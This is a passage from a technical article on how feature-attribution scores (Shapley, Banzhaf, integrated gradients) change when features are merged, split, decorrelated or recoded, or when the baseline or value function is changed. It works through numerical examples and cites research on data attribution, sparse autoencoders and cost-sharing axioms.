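v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j}) = v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

This is equivalent to a dividend of zero for every coalition that contains both i and j. The merging formula then gives no change in credit. By the sum rule, the merged player must also get exactly the combined credit of its two members.

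Disjointly productive features can still interact with other features. In the model 0.3ac + 0.7bc, a and b each interact with c but not with each other. With all three features at 1, the credits are 0.15 for a, 0.35 for b and 0.5 for c. If the analyst merges a and b, the merged feature gets 0.5 and c still gets 0.5.

The condition is stricter than necessary for a particular model. In ab + c, a and b aren't disjointly productive, yet merging them is harmless. In larger models, merging can also be harmless because the effects of positive and negative dividends cancel out.

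Besner then proves that the Shapley value is the only rule with three properties: the scores add up to the full total, a player's score doesn't change when another player who is disjointly productive with it leaves the game, and merging two disjointly productive players doesn't change anyone else's score.

The proof splits each player into separate parts, one for each coalition the player belongs to, so three players become twelve parts. Parts of the same player never interact, so by the merging property and the sum rule their scores must add up to the player's original score. Each part now belongs to only one coalition, and removing the parts outside that coalition does not affect it. The remaining parts are interchangeable and must share the dividend equally, which gives the formula for the Shapley value.

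The result can also reduce computation. Suppose a model has 20 features and the analyst knows that 11 of them don't interact with one another. Merging those 11 leaves 10 features, so computing the exact credits of the other nine takes 1,024 evaluations of v instead of 1,048,576.

### Splitting a feature

Splitting reverses merging, but the effect of a split also depends on how the parts combine, which the original feature list doesn't show. Suppose a model outputs m · c, with both features at 1, so that m and c get ½ each. The analyst then finds that m comes from two parts, a and b, and lists them separately.

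| How m depends on a and b | Credit to a | Credit to b | Joint credit of a and b | Credit to c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = ab | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| m = 0.3a + 0.7b | 0.15 | 0.35 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| m = max(a, b) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The credit to c ranges from 1/3 to 2/3, although the output for this input and the role of c are the same in all three cases. An analyst who works only with m and c can't tell which row applies.

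The table also covers the second kind of agreement Haller studies, the *association agreement*, in which the arrival of either partner counts as the arrival of both. With such an agreement between a and b, the model abc behaves like max(a, b) · c, and the joint credit of a and b falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

When the output requires every part, a feature can gain almost all the credit by being split into many parts. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, study payments to people who supply training data and might register under several names. If the output requires all n suppliers and one of them splits into k necessary parts, that supplier's total share rises from 1/n to k/(n + k − 1). With two suppliers, splitting into two parts raises the share from 1/2 to 2/3, and splitting into nine raises it to 9/10. Burnat and Davidson conclude that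 no payment rule can both give every registered name its exact Shapley value and make registering extra names unprofitable.

Their remedy is to group the data before assigning credit, using evidence such as similarity between examples. This can catch a supplier who submits copies, but not one who divides a dataset into dissimilar pieces, unless there is other evidence of common ownership. Similarly, the Shapley formula doesn't determine whether two model features belong together, so the analyst needs a reason from outside the formula.

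Splitting doesn't have to involve a strict requirement for every part. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, consider suppliers who each contribute a group of data points drawn from the same source. Write U(s) for the expected performance of a model trained on s points. They prove that splitting a group raises its expected joint credit if

U(s + 3) − 3U(s + 2) + 3U(s + 1) − U(s) > 0

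Learning curves that level off often satisfy this condition. If each new data point closes half the remaining gap to perfect performance, the first four values are 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and the expression equals 0.125. When s = 0, the expression is the average dividend of three data points, the same quantity that determined the result in the three-feature examples. In an experiment, Lee and colleagues kept one supplier's data fixed while a competitor divided its own data into smaller and smaller groups, and the first supplier's credit fell.

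### The Banzhaf value

A different way of assigning credit might avoid these shifts, but it could not both share out the full total and ignore the players' names. Knudsen and Østerdal (2005) prove in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games* that no rule with both properties can prevent gains from both merging and splitting, even in convex games. The product abc shows why. Any such rule gives 1/3 to each of the three features, and 1/2 to each of the two that remain after a merger, so the merged pair's total changes from 2/3 to 1/2.

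The *Banzhaf value*, which John Banzhaf introduced in 1965 to measure voting power, gives up the sum rule. It averages a feature's effect over all coalitions of the other features, with equal weight on each coalition:

βᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ_S [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Weighting every coalition equally is like tossing a fair coin to decide whether each of the other features is present. The Shapley value instead gives equal total weight to each coalition size, so each mid-sized coalition counts for less because there are more of them.

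The Banzhaf value can also be computed from dividends. A feature in a coalition of t members triggers the dividend D only if the other t − 1 members are present, which happens with probability 1/2ᵗ⁻¹, so each member gets D/2ᵗ⁻¹. Two members together get D/2ᵗ⁻². If the analyst merges them, the coalition has t − 1 members, and the merged feature also gets D/2ᵗ⁻². This holds for every coalition, so the merged feature's score is always the sum of the two original scores.

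*An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (Lehrer, 1988) uses merging to characterise that value. Casajus (2010) explains in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value* that Lehrer's main theorems assume only that merging two players never lowers their total score, along with more standard requirements. Lehrer also showed that if merging must preserve the total exactly, the scores in two-player games determine the scores in all larger games. The Shapley and Banzhaf values agree for two players, so this property alone distinguishes them in games with three or more players. Casajus later proved that two requirements are enough to single out the Banzhaf value: a merged pair gets the sum of its members' scores, and a player who adds the same amount to every coalition gets that amount.

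On the three models, the Banzhaf scores are as follows.

| Model | a and b, listed separately | a and b, merged | c before | c after | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Maximum | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 3/2 | 1 |

The pair's score stays the same in every row, as Lehrer's property requires. However, the last two columns show that the scores don't always add up to the change in the model's output. Each model's output rises by 1 from baseline to input, but before the merger the scores add up to 3/4 or 3/2. Dividing the scores by their total would restore the sum rule, but the merger would then change the pair's score from 2/3 to 1/2 in the product and the maximum, and from 2/3 to 1 in the median, as it does under the Shapley value.

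In these examples, merging or splitting the other features also changes c's credit under the Banzhaf value, and by more than under the Shapley value. The change is a quarter rather than a sixth for the product and the maximum, and a half rather than a third for the median.

Lehrer's property also applies to only two features at a time. If the analyst merges all three features of the product at once, the merged feature scores 1, although the separate scores sum to 3/4. Merging a and b first preserves their joint score of 1/2 but doubles the score of c to 1/2, so the scores already sum to 1 before the second merger. Burnat and Davidson find the same limit for splitting. If one of two necessary suppliers splits into two necessary parts, the Banzhaf scores of its parts still sum to 1/2, but if it splits into three, they sum to 3/8.

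### Choosing scores that tolerate relabelling

An analyst who wants scores that don't depend on how the features are labelled can use either the Banzhaf value or the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value suits an analyst who wants to know whether two particular features have the same joint score when listed as one, and who doesn't need the scores to add up to the whole output. An analyst who needs percentages of the output should use the Shapley value and report the feature list with it, because merging features a and b can change c's share from a third of the output to half or none.

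A third option is to compute Shapley values for the smallest units and add them up for each group. A group's total then doesn't depend on how the other units are grouped. Individual examples are an obvious smallest unit for training data, but a model's features often have no such natural unit. The m · c example shows that dividing one feature further can change the credit of another.

Dividends are easier to carry from one feature list to another. When an analyst merges a and b into m, the dividend of {m, c} is the sum of the old dividends of {a, c}, {b, c} and {a, b, c}. For the median, this is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which is why c gets no credit. With all the dividends for a detailed list, an analyst can calculate the Shapley or Banzhaf scores for any coarser grouping without running the model again. But a list of 20 features has more than a million dividends, and an analyst can't recover a finer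 list's dividends from these sums.

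## How do correlation and the baseline interact with the choice of features?

The Shapley examples so far gave absent features a value of zero. When features are correlated, as real ones often are, the way absent features are handled can affect credit as much as the feature list does. Suppose a lender wants to know how a model would score an applicant who earns $200,000 if the savings feature were absent. The lender could fill in zero, the savings of randomly chosen applicants, or the savings of applicants who also earn $200,000.

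### Three value functions

A *value function* defines v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are present. The lender's three options are the three usual value functions.

| Value function | Values of the absent features | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | those of one reference input x′ | f(x_S, x′_rest) |
| Interventional, or marginal | drawn from the data, ignoring the present features | E[f(x_S, X_rest)] |
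| Conditional, or observational | drawn from the data, given the present features | E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] |

Here E is an average over the data. Under the last two rules, v with no features present is the model's average output, so the credits add up to this prediction minus that average.

The interventional and conditional rules agree for every model if the features are independent, because the present features give no information about the absent ones. In a linear model, averaging over an absent feature is the same as setting it to its mean. The interventional rule therefore credits each feature with its weight times its difference from the mean, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), whether or not the features are correlated. A fixed baseline at the mean gives the same scores, so all three rules agree if the features are also independent.

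Some software draws a value for each absent feature separately, which also breaks the correlations among the absent features. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts found this variant the clearest, although it produces even more unrealistic combinations of values.

### A duplicated feature

Suppose a model uses only X₁, with f = x₁, and X₂ is an exact copy of X₁. Both features have mean zero and equal 1 at the input.

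| Value function | v, no features | v, X₁ only | v, X₂ only | v, both | Credit to X₁ | Credit to X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two rules differ only when X₂ is present alone. The interventional rule draws X₁ from the whole dataset, where its average is 0. The conditional rule draws X₁ only from cases where X₂ is 1, and in those cases X₁ is also 1.

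If the analyst lists a third copy, each copy gets a conditional credit of 1/3. Any one copy is enough to determine the output, so the copies behave like the features in the maximum model from the previous section. The interventional credits are 1, 0 and 0.

Under conditional Shapley values, an unused feature that imperfectly copies a used one gets more credit than an independent feature would and less than an exact copy would. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) derives these values for a linear model of two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. For the model f = x₁ at (1, 1), x₁ gets 1 − ρ/2 and the unused feature, x₂, gets ρ/2. With a correlation of 0.6, x₂ gets 0.3. With a correlation of −0.6, x₂ gets −0.3 and x₁ gets 1.3.

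The disagreement disappears if the analyst describes the pair by its half-sum and half-difference:

s = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and d = (x₁ − x₂)/2

The model becomes f = s + d, and s is 1 at the input. For exact copies, d is always 0. A constant is independent of everything else, so both rules give s a credit of 1 and d a credit of 0.

However, these credits don't show which copy the model reads. A model that reads only X₂, or the average of the two, also gets 1 and 0, because these models differ only in their weight on d, which never varies.

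### Which value function is right?

Researchers disagree about whether X₂ deserves any credit in the duplicate example. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that it doesn't. They distinguish a feature in the world, such as a person's income, from the number that enters the model. Income and savings may affect each other in the world, but an analyst can change one input number and leave the other alone. The average output after such a change is the interventional value, whatever the causal relations between the real features. They reject conditional credit because it gives X₂ a share even though changing X₂ never changes the output.

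Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression. The model used only three of its ten features, but the conditional rule also assigned credit to the other seven. They point out that an analyst checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that the model uses a forbidden feature.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) defends the conditional rule. When features are tightly related, many formulas give the same outputs on all realistic data, but interventional credit depends on which formula the model uses. *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with X₁ = 2X₂, which could be one price in two currencies. The models 10x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 19x₂ both equal 21x₂ on such data. At (2, 1), with means of zero, the interventional credits are 20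 and 1 for the first model and 2 and 19 for the second. The conditional rule gives each feature a credit of 10.5 in both models.

Interventional credit can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made identical predictions on 98.5% of the data. Interventional credit for sex was zero in the second network, while the conditional credits were similar in both. Zero correctly describes how the second network responds when only the sex input changes, but the network may still treat men and women differently because other inputs can stand in for sex.

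Interventional credit also depends on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. Frye and colleagues tested this with an outlier detector on synthetic data. In normal cases, 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden value, and in outliers the first five features followed the opposite value. A correct explanation should give those five the most credit. The interventional rule failed to do so for about a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, because mixing values from different cases created new outliers. The conditional rule made far fewer errors, but the researchers could sample directly from the true distribution, which is rarely possible with real data.

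With real data, the conditional rule needs an estimate for every set of present features. If each of a person's values is unique in the dataset, any one value identifies that person. Sundararajan and Najmi show that every feature then gets the same credit, whatever the model. Zhao and colleagues give an example with 100 samples and the model f = 10x₂, where X₁ and X₂ are independent. One sample has an unusually large x₁ and a prediction of 10. Because no other sample shares its x₁, the estimated credit for X₁ is about 5, even though the model doesn't use X₁. Smoothing the data or assuming a simple distribution reduces this error but can remove real relationships between features.

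*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) calls the choice between the interventional and conditional rules a catch-22. Suppose a dataset contains X₁, X₂ and an engineered feature X₃ = X₁X₂. The interventional rule replaces X₃ while keeping the other two, which almost always produces an impossible input. The conditional rule avoids this, but the credit it gives each feature depends on which redundant features the analyst includes.

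Their example starts with features A and B and adds C, a copy of B. With two features, A is equally likely to join first or second. With three, it joins before both copies with probability 1/3 and after at least one of them with probability 2/3. Its conditional credit is therefore

φ(A) = ⅓[v(A) − v(∅)] + ⅔[v(A, B) − v(B)]

instead of the same two differences weighted ½ each. For instance, suppose A and B are independent with means of zero, and the model computes AB at (1, 1). Adding C raises A's credit from 1/2 to 2/3 and leaves B and C with 1/6 each. If A and B don't interact, as in the model A + B, A's credit stays the same and B shares its own with C. Kumar and colleagues note that if B is a sensitive attribute and C is an apparently harmless proxy, two fairness audits of what is effectively the same function could report different numbers.

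Causal knowledge can settle some of these cases. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal to add causes before their effects, so that if B causes C, C gets no credit and A and B keep their original credits. The scores then depend on how much the analyst knows about the causes, which they consider a serious limitation. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead puts causal relations into the value function, so that a feature's credit includes its effects through other features. In the duplicate example, X₂ would get credit if it caused X₁, but not if X₁ caused X₂.

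In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply to Kumar and colleagues by recommending the interventional rule for explaining a particular model and the conditional rule for learning about the world from data. They tested the first recommendation on a loan model by setting each applicant's highest-ranked features to their means. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. This was almost guaranteed, because interventional credit in a linear model is the change produced by setting a feature to its mean.

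In the second, more informative test, Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. Ranking the genes by conditional credit recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional credit. In a separate model of mortality that didn't use body mass index (BMI), adding BMI to the feature list gave it conditional credit and lowered the credit of the features the model used.

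Rozenfeld argues that the two rules are not both acceptable. For two features, Rozenfeld interprets the conditional Shapley value as the average of the credits from a world in which X₁ causes X₂ and a world in which X₂ causes X₁. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional rule treats correlation as causation, whereas the interventional rule has only practical problems with unrealistic inputs. But every Shapley value averages over the orders in which features are added, so this argument depends on reading each order as a causal claim. Conditional credit can also measure how much each feature helps to predict the model's output, which requires no causal claim.

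The interventional rule is more common in practice. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for models built from decision trees, use the interventional rule by default. An analyst who wants to know which inputs to change should use the interventional rule, and one who wants to know which features carry the relevant information should use the conditional rule.

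### Decorrelating the features first

The two rules agree on independent features, so an analyst can avoid choosing between them by rewriting the data in independent features before assigning credit. The credits can still depend on which independent features the analyst uses, because the same data can have many sets of them.

Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent standard Gaussian variables and the output is 3z₁ + 4z₂. At (1, 1) the credits are 3 and 4. Now rotate the axes so that the first points along (3, 4)/5:

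u₁ = (3z₁ + 4z₂)/5 and u₂ = (−4z₁ + 3z₂)/5

The new coordinates are also independent standard Gaussians, and their values at the input are 7/5 and −1/5. The output is 5u₁, so the credits are 7 and 0. Other rotations can give the first axis any credit between about −0.04 and 7.04. The interventional and conditional value functions give the same credits in every one of these bases.

The Gaussian assumption matters in this example. For most other distributions, rotated coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, so requiring full independence leaves fewer linear bases to choose from. Whitening, which Cain applied to activations, only removes correlations and equalises variances, so it does not determine the rotation. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, describe five natural choices, each optimal under a different criterion, such as staying close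 to the original features or capturing as much variation as possible in the first few new ones.

These choices give different credits even for the simple model f = x₁, again at (1, 1), when the features are Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6.

| New features | Credit to the first | Credit to the second |
|---|---|---|
| Whitened versions closest to X₁ and X₂ | 0.75 | 0.25 |
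| Half-sum and half-difference, rescaled | 1 | 0 |
| X₁, and the part of X₂ that X₁ doesn't predict | 1 | 0 |
| X₂, and the part of X₁ that X₂ doesn't predict | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In the last two rows, the analyst keeps one feature and removes its influence from the other. Swapping the two features' roles moves 0.6 of the credit to X₂, which the model doesn't use.

*Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2025) proposes decorrelating features before scoring their importance. The method maps the data to independent hidden variables, scores each variable, and gives each original feature a share of those scores that depends on how strongly the feature responds to the variables. The result measures how much of the variation in an outcome each feature carries, rather than dividing one prediction among the features.

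For two exact copies with variance 1 and an outcome equal to X₁ plus noise, Du and colleagues' formula gives each copy a score of 1 if the first hidden variable is the shared value and the second is unrelated noise. If the data are Gaussian and the hidden variables are rotated by 45 degrees, each copy gets 1/2. Du and colleagues acknowledge this kind of dependence on the hidden variables. They describe their method as a family of measures and report the settings that select one.

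Experiments on images also give mixed results. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 attribution methods with five decorrelation techniques. The networks classified small images of Tetris-like shapes on correlated backgrounds, and the researchers checked whether the pixels with the most credit belonged to the shapes. Three of the techniques brought average performance almost up to the level for uncorrelated backgrounds. The other two, one of which gives results that depend on the order of the pixels, helped less. The benefit also varied between attribution methods and between networks.

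Clark and colleagues trained a new network for each technique, so this experiment doesn't compare different descriptions of one network. They also counted all credit to the background as an error, but a network can use background pixels to cancel noise that overlaps the shape. In that case, the credit correctly reflects how the network works.

### Moving the baseline

A fixed baseline avoids the choice between interventional and conditional averages, but the analyst still has to choose the baseline. In the earlier linear model f = 2h₁ + h₂, the credits at (3, 2) are 6 and 2 with a baseline of (0, 0). With a baseline of (1, 2), only h₁ differs from the baseline, by 2, so the credits are 4 and 0. They add up to 4 instead of 8 because the model already outputs 4 at the new baseline.

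For a linear model in any basis, the credit of direction bᵢ is

φᵢ = (g · bᵢ)(aᵢ − a′ᵢ)

where a′ᵢ is the baseline's coefficient. The other directions in the basis therefore affect a feature's credit only through the difference between the activation and the baseline.

With a baseline of (0, 0), the credit for (1, 0) was 6, 2 or −2, depending on whether the second direction was (0, 1), (1, 1) or (2, 1). With a baseline of (1, 2), it is 4 in all three cases. The difference between activation and baseline is then (2, 0), which lies along (1, 0), so the second direction always gets zero credit. A baseline that differs from the activation along only one feature direction removes the dependence on the rest of the basis, but it limits the analysis to that one change.

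In a nonlinear model, moving the baseline can also change the slopes that determine credit. Sarpong and Commey return to the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), where integrated gradients gives each feature 1/2 with a baseline of (0, 0). With a baseline of (1, 0), x₁ doesn't change, so x₂ gets the full credit of 1.

Describing the same input with different features can change the baseline by accident. Suppose a model's output is twice the temperature in degrees Celsius, and the temperature is 20°C. With a baseline of 0°C, the temperature gets a credit of 40. If the analyst switches to Fahrenheit and again sets the baseline to zero, the credit becomes about 75.6, because 0°F is about −17.8°C. To keep the same baseline, the analyst must convert it to 32°F.

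### Switching off every latent

Sparse autoencoders can shift the baseline in the same way. The decoder computes ĥ = Dz + c, where c is the *decoder bias*, so the rebuilt activation is c when every latent is zero. This is usually neither the zero activation nor the mean activation. The mean is c plus the average contribution of the latents and the average reconstruction error.

The baseline also depends on how the analyst removes the latents. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses the common approach of subtracting their contributions from the original activation. Subtracting all of them leaves c plus the reconstruction error for that input, so the baseline varies between inputs. Replacing the activation with the SAE's output before switching off the latents removes the error and leaves only c.

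Two SAEs with the same directions can therefore give different credits, even if both reconstruct the activation perfectly. Suppose two SAEs for the model 2h₁ + h₂ both use the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). At the activation (3, 2), their codes and credits could be as follows.

| Decoder bias | Code | Credit to the first latent | Credit to the second latent | Output with all latents off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
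| (0, 0) | (3, 2) | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | (2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If an analyst reported each latent's attribution as a percentage of the latents' total, the first latent would get 75% with one SAE and 100% with the other. The two results have different baselines, even though "all latents off" describes both.

SAEs trained on the same layer can have different baselines even when the activations are centred before training. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), the SAEs receive activations with the mean already subtracted, so a decoder bias of zero would correspond to the mean activation. But each SAE learns its own biases from a different random start, so the point with all latents off can still vary between SAEs.

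The choice of baseline also matters for a single latent. Guo and colleagues compared setting a latent to zero with setting it to its average. Zeroing a latent changes nothing directly at words where it is already inactive, but setting it to its average adds some of its direction there, so a latent can receive credit for being inactive. In 213 of the 548 zero-ablations with a non-negligible effect, the latent was never active at the prompt's final position, so only setting it to its average changed the activation there.

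An analyst can compare two dictionaries from the same baseline by treating the decoder bias and the reconstruction error as two extra features. In a linear model with a zero baseline, the credits of the latents, the bias and the error then add up to the output, g · h. In the example, the second SAE's bias gets the missing 4 units, so both lists add up to 8. The first latent still gets 6 with one SAE and 4 with the other, but the analyst can now see that the difference went to the bias.

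## Which changes of features leave each method's scores unchanged?

Two analysts can use the same model, input and baseline but describe the features differently. Whether their scores match depends on the attribution method, because each method evaluates the model at different points between the baseline and the input.

### Corners and the diagonal

With n features and a fixed baseline, the Shapley value uses the model's output at 2ⁿ points, one for each way of setting every feature to either its baseline value or its input value. These points are the corners of a box whose edges are parallel to the feature directions, with the baseline and the input at opposite corners. Integrated gradients (IG) uses only the model's gradient along the box's diagonal from the baseline to the input.

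Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, describe both IG and the Shapley value in terms of paths. A path method moves from the baseline to the input along a curve and assigns each feature the change in output that comes from changing that feature. IG uses a single path. The Shapley value averages over n! paths, each of which changes the features one at a time from their baseline values to their input values.

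A linear change of basis generally changes the directions of the edges, which moves every corner except the baseline and the input. For example, if the activation is (3, 2) and the baseline is zero, the other two corners are (3, 0) and (0, 2) in the standard basis. With the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), they are (1, 0) and (2, 2). A nonlinear model's outputs at the first two points don't determine its outputs at the second two. The diagonal from the baseline to the input is the same line in both bases.

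The straight line is also the only path along which no coordinate reverses direction in any linear basis. A coordinate with the same value at both ends must stay constant if it never reverses, and only the straight line keeps all such coordinates constant.

### Merging and mixing features

The model xyz, evaluated at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, is enough to show a difference between the two methods. Both give each feature a score of 1/3. If the analyst merges x and y into one feature m that moves both from 0 to 1 together, the model becomes m²z.

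As with the product abc earlier, the merger lowers the pair's joint Shapley credit from 2/3 to 1/2. IG averages slopes along the diagonal. A fraction α of the way along it, the slope with respect to m is 2α², which averages 2/3, and the slope with respect to z is α², which averages 1/3. The merged feature's IG credit therefore equals the sum of its parts' credits, and z's credit is unchanged.

An analyst can also replace x and y with two mixtures of them, the half-sum p = (x + y)/2 and the half-difference q = (x − y)/2. The model is then (p² − q²)z, and the input has p = 1, q = 0 and z = 1.

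| Features | Shapley credits | IG credits |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| m, z | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| p, q, z | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 |

In the last row, z has the same direction and coefficient as in the first row, but its Shapley credit is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

IG behaves differently because it reduces the model to one list of slopes. Write ḡ for the gradient averaged along the diagonal:

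ḡ = ∫₀¹ ∇f(h′ + α(h − h′)) dα

Raising the coefficient aᵢ moves the activation along bᵢ, so the average slope with respect to aᵢ is ḡ · bᵢ. The credit is therefore

φᵢ = (ḡ · bᵢ)(aᵢ − a′ᵢ)

This is the earlier formula for a linear model, with the average gradient ḡ in place of the fixed weights g. For a given input and baseline, IG gives any smooth model the same scores as a linear model with weights ḡ, and that linear model is the same in every linear basis. The earlier results about linear models therefore carry over, including the problem that a direction's credit depends on the other directions in the basis, because they affect its coefficient. The same holds for gradient times input, with the gradient at the input in place of ḡ.

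The two methods give the same scores in every linear basis if the model is quadratic. Both split the product of two features equally between them and give the square of a feature to that feature. A linear change of basis turns a quadratic model into another quadratic model, so this holds in every such basis. Their scores can differ only when the model has higher-order terms, such as m²z.

Sundararajan and Najmi show how to get from Shapley values to IG by dividing each feature's move from baseline to input into equal steps, treating every step as a separate player, and adding up the Shapley values of each feature's steps. The corners become a grid, and random paths through a fine grid stay close to the diagonal, which is the path IG uses. For a smooth model, the totals therefore approach the IG scores as the number of steps grows. In m²z, m's credit is 1/2 with one step per feature, 7/12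 with two and 0.65 with ten, and it approaches 2/3.

Applying the Shapley value in stages merges features unintentionally. Sundararajan and Najmi criticise Deep SHAP, which works through a network layer by layer, for this reason. If a network computes xy first and then multiplies by z, the method gives 1/2 to z and 1/4 each to x and y. If the network computes yz first, x gets the 1/2, even though the function is the same. IG would give the same uneven scores if an analyst applied it in stages, because the intermediate value xy is a nonlinear function of x and y.

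### Recoding one feature at a time

Nonlinear recoding reverses the comparison. For the model xy at input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), both methods assign each feature a score of 1/2. Suppose the analyst replaces x with u = x², so the model becomes √u · y. The input and baseline values stay the same.

The Shapley credits remain 1/2 each, because the four corners are the same points as before and the outputs there are still 0, 0, 0 and 1. For IG, the slope with respect to u is y/(2√u), which equals √α/2 on the new diagonal and averages 1/3. The slope with respect to y is √α there and averages 2/3. IG therefore gives 1/3 to u and 2/3 to y.

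A straight line in u and y is a curve in x and y. With u = x², x has reached 1/2 a quarter of the way along, while y is only 1/4. More of the change in x happens while y is small, so it adds less to the product. In general, if u = xᵏ, u's credit is 1/(k + 1), which is 1/10 for the ninth power and 9/10 for the ninth root. By choosing k, an analyst could give u any share between 0 and 1 without changing any predictions. Replacing income with its logarithm is a common recoding of the same kind.

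Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2022) prove in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* that conditional Shapley values also stay the same when the analyst recodes each feature separately, using smooth invertible functions with smooth inverses. This is because a condition such as "income is $50,000" selects the same applicants as the matching condition on the logarithm of income. Interventional Shapley values stay the same too, because the interventional rule averages the same outputs before and after recoding.

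In Amoukou and colleagues' proposition, a single feature can consist of several numbers. If latitude and longitude count as one feature, "location", rotating the map changes no scores, but it can change them if latitude and longitude are separate features. Amoukou and colleagues also point out that the result applies to one model written in two ways. Training afresh on recoded data usually produces a different model, and its scores may differ for that reason.

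Rescaling or shifting a feature doesn't change either method's scores, as long as the analyst converts the baseline too. Sun and Sundararajan (2011) prove this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*.

The following table compares the four methods, assuming that the analyst converts the baseline each time.

| Change of features | Shapley value | IG | Gradient times input | Ablation |
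|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale or shift one feature | same | same | same | same |
| Recode one feature nonlinearly | same | can change | can change | same |
| Merge two features | can differ from their sum | equals their sum | equals their sum | can differ from their sum |
| Merge or linearly mix the other features among themselves | can change | same | same | same |

The first two rows are about the recoded feature's score, the third is about the merged feature's score, and the last is about the scores of the features left alone. Ablation generally breaks the sum rule, but it does well in the last row because removing one feature doesn't require deciding how to divide the others.

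### The cost-sharing axioms

Economists chose between these properties before machine-learning researchers did. In cost sharing, f is the cost of producing given quantities of several goods, and the problem is to set a price per unit for each. A good's *Aumann–Shapley price* is its average marginal cost as production of all the goods grows from zero in fixed proportions. Multiplying this price by the good's quantity gives its IG score with a zero baseline. According to the survey *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (1988), the first application was a 1978 proposal for sharing the cost of a telephone service among its users. Cornell University adopted the method for its internal telephone bills.

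*The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms* (Samet and Tauman, 1982) shows that these prices are the only ones that satisfy five requirements for smooth cost functions with no fixed cost.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Rescaling | The price per ton is 1,000 times the price per kilogram. |
| Consistency | If the cost depends only on the total quantity of several goods, they all have the same price per unit. |
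| Additivity | If the cost is the sum of two costs, such as labour and materials, each price is the sum of the prices for the two parts. |
| Positivity | If producing more never lowers the cost, no price is negative. |
| Cost sharing | Prices times quantities add up to the total cost. |

The first four axioms alone imply that every price is a weighted average of marginal costs along the diagonal, with the same weights for every good. Putting all the weight on the final point gives marginal cost pricing, the counterpart of gradient times input. Cost sharing, which is the sum rule, requires equal weights along the whole diagonal.

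The Shapley value fails the consistency axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of two goods that cost (x₁ + x₂)³ to produce, with quantities of 5 and 1 and a total cost of 216. IG assigns 180 and 36, or 36 per unit. The Shapley value assigns 170 and 46, or 34 per unit for the first good and 46 for the second, although a unit of either costs the same to produce. If the analyst listed the first good as five separate goods of one unit each, the Shapley value would assign 36 to every unit.

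Samet and Tauman also consider a composite good that contains one unit each of two other goods. They call it natural for the composite's price to be the sum of the two goods' prices. This property gives m a credit of 2/3 in the xyz example.

Sprumont (2005), in *On the discrete version of the Aumann-Shapley cost-sharing method*, uses a closely related property as an axiom, namely that agents never profit from merging or splitting their consumption. Each agent requests a whole number of units. The method treats each unit as a player in the Shapley formula and charges agents for the units they consume. Sprumont proves that it is the only additive method that satisfies this axiom and charges nothing to agents who don't affect the cost. Knudsen and Østerdal's impossibility result for merging and splitting doesn't apply because their players have no size, whereas a merged agent in Sprumont's model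 keeps all of its members' units.

Young (1985) derives the Aumann–Shapley prices without assuming additivity in *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation*. Young requires that a product's cost per unit must fall if its marginal cost falls everywhere, so that managers gain from making production more efficient. The Aumann–Shapley method is the only "symmetric" method with this property. The symmetry must involve prices per unit. Otherwise the Shapley value would also qualify, because it rewards lower marginal costs and treats interchangeable products alike when their quantities are equal.

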